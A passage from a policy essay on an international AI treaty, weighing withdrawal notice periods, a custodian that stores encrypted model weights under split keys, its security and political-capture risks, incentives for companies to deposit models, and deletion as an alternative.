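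Governments could also borrow from the removal of Iran's uranium in 2015, but they would have to remove chips rather than the weights file. Scher and colleagues would require a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. They say they found no real precedent for this. They also suggest putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if a party withdrew. Finke would ask for only four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have taken to build a large data centre, because he wants governments to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

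### Objections to a custodian of weights

Critics could fairly object that a custodian would gather the world's most dangerous models in one place. If a company keeps a readable copy of its model, this objection is decisive. If it doesn't, the custodian replaces the company as the target, and what matters is which of them has better security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company yet had security that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A custodian that only stored encrypted files could probably do better, because it would need few staff and no network connection. Once it began running the models for thousands of customers, it would have much the same weaknesses as a company. Storing each model separately, with its own key, would at least prevent one theft from exposing them all.

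A custodian could also fall under the influence of a government. The draft treaty shows how easily this might happen, because its technical body would have to pass everything it learns about compliance to the United States and China. Another article bars governments from access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but a custodian would need a much clearer rule that weights are not information to be shared. Split keys help against a single disloyal official or a host state, but not if the key holders conspire. Countries outside the Executive Council might see an arrangement run by the two leading AI powers as captured from the start.

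Persuading owners to deposit their models may be the hardest part. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan did. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A deposit scheme, by contrast, would require the leader to give up part of its advantage. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the lead may be fairly small. But a government that expects those seven months to decide the race will want a lot in return for giving them up.

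Belfield suggests that governments could let companies buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they obey the rules. One of those rules could be to deposit their model weights. This incentive would put more pressure on companies than on the countries that design or make the chips. Governments could also begin with deposits of models that companies have decided not to release.

If nobody needs the model, it might be simpler to delete it, which would leave no file to guard and no custodian to capture. Deletion would also cost less. Inspectors could not prove that every other copy was gone, whether the model was deleted or deposited. But owners may accept a deposit when they would refuse to destroy something valuable, and researchers may need the model to study its behaviour or to test defences against a stolen copy. Deletion would not remove the ability to make the model again, because the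 company would still have its training data, its methods and probably its chips.

Governments could place a model in custody first and decide later whether to delete it. Any two of the three shareholders could make the encrypted file permanently unreadable by destroying their shares, but one could not do so alone. The custodian could therefore hold the model for a fixed period and delete it at the end unless the shareholders agreed to keep it. The others would still have to trust that neither of the two had kept a copy of its share.
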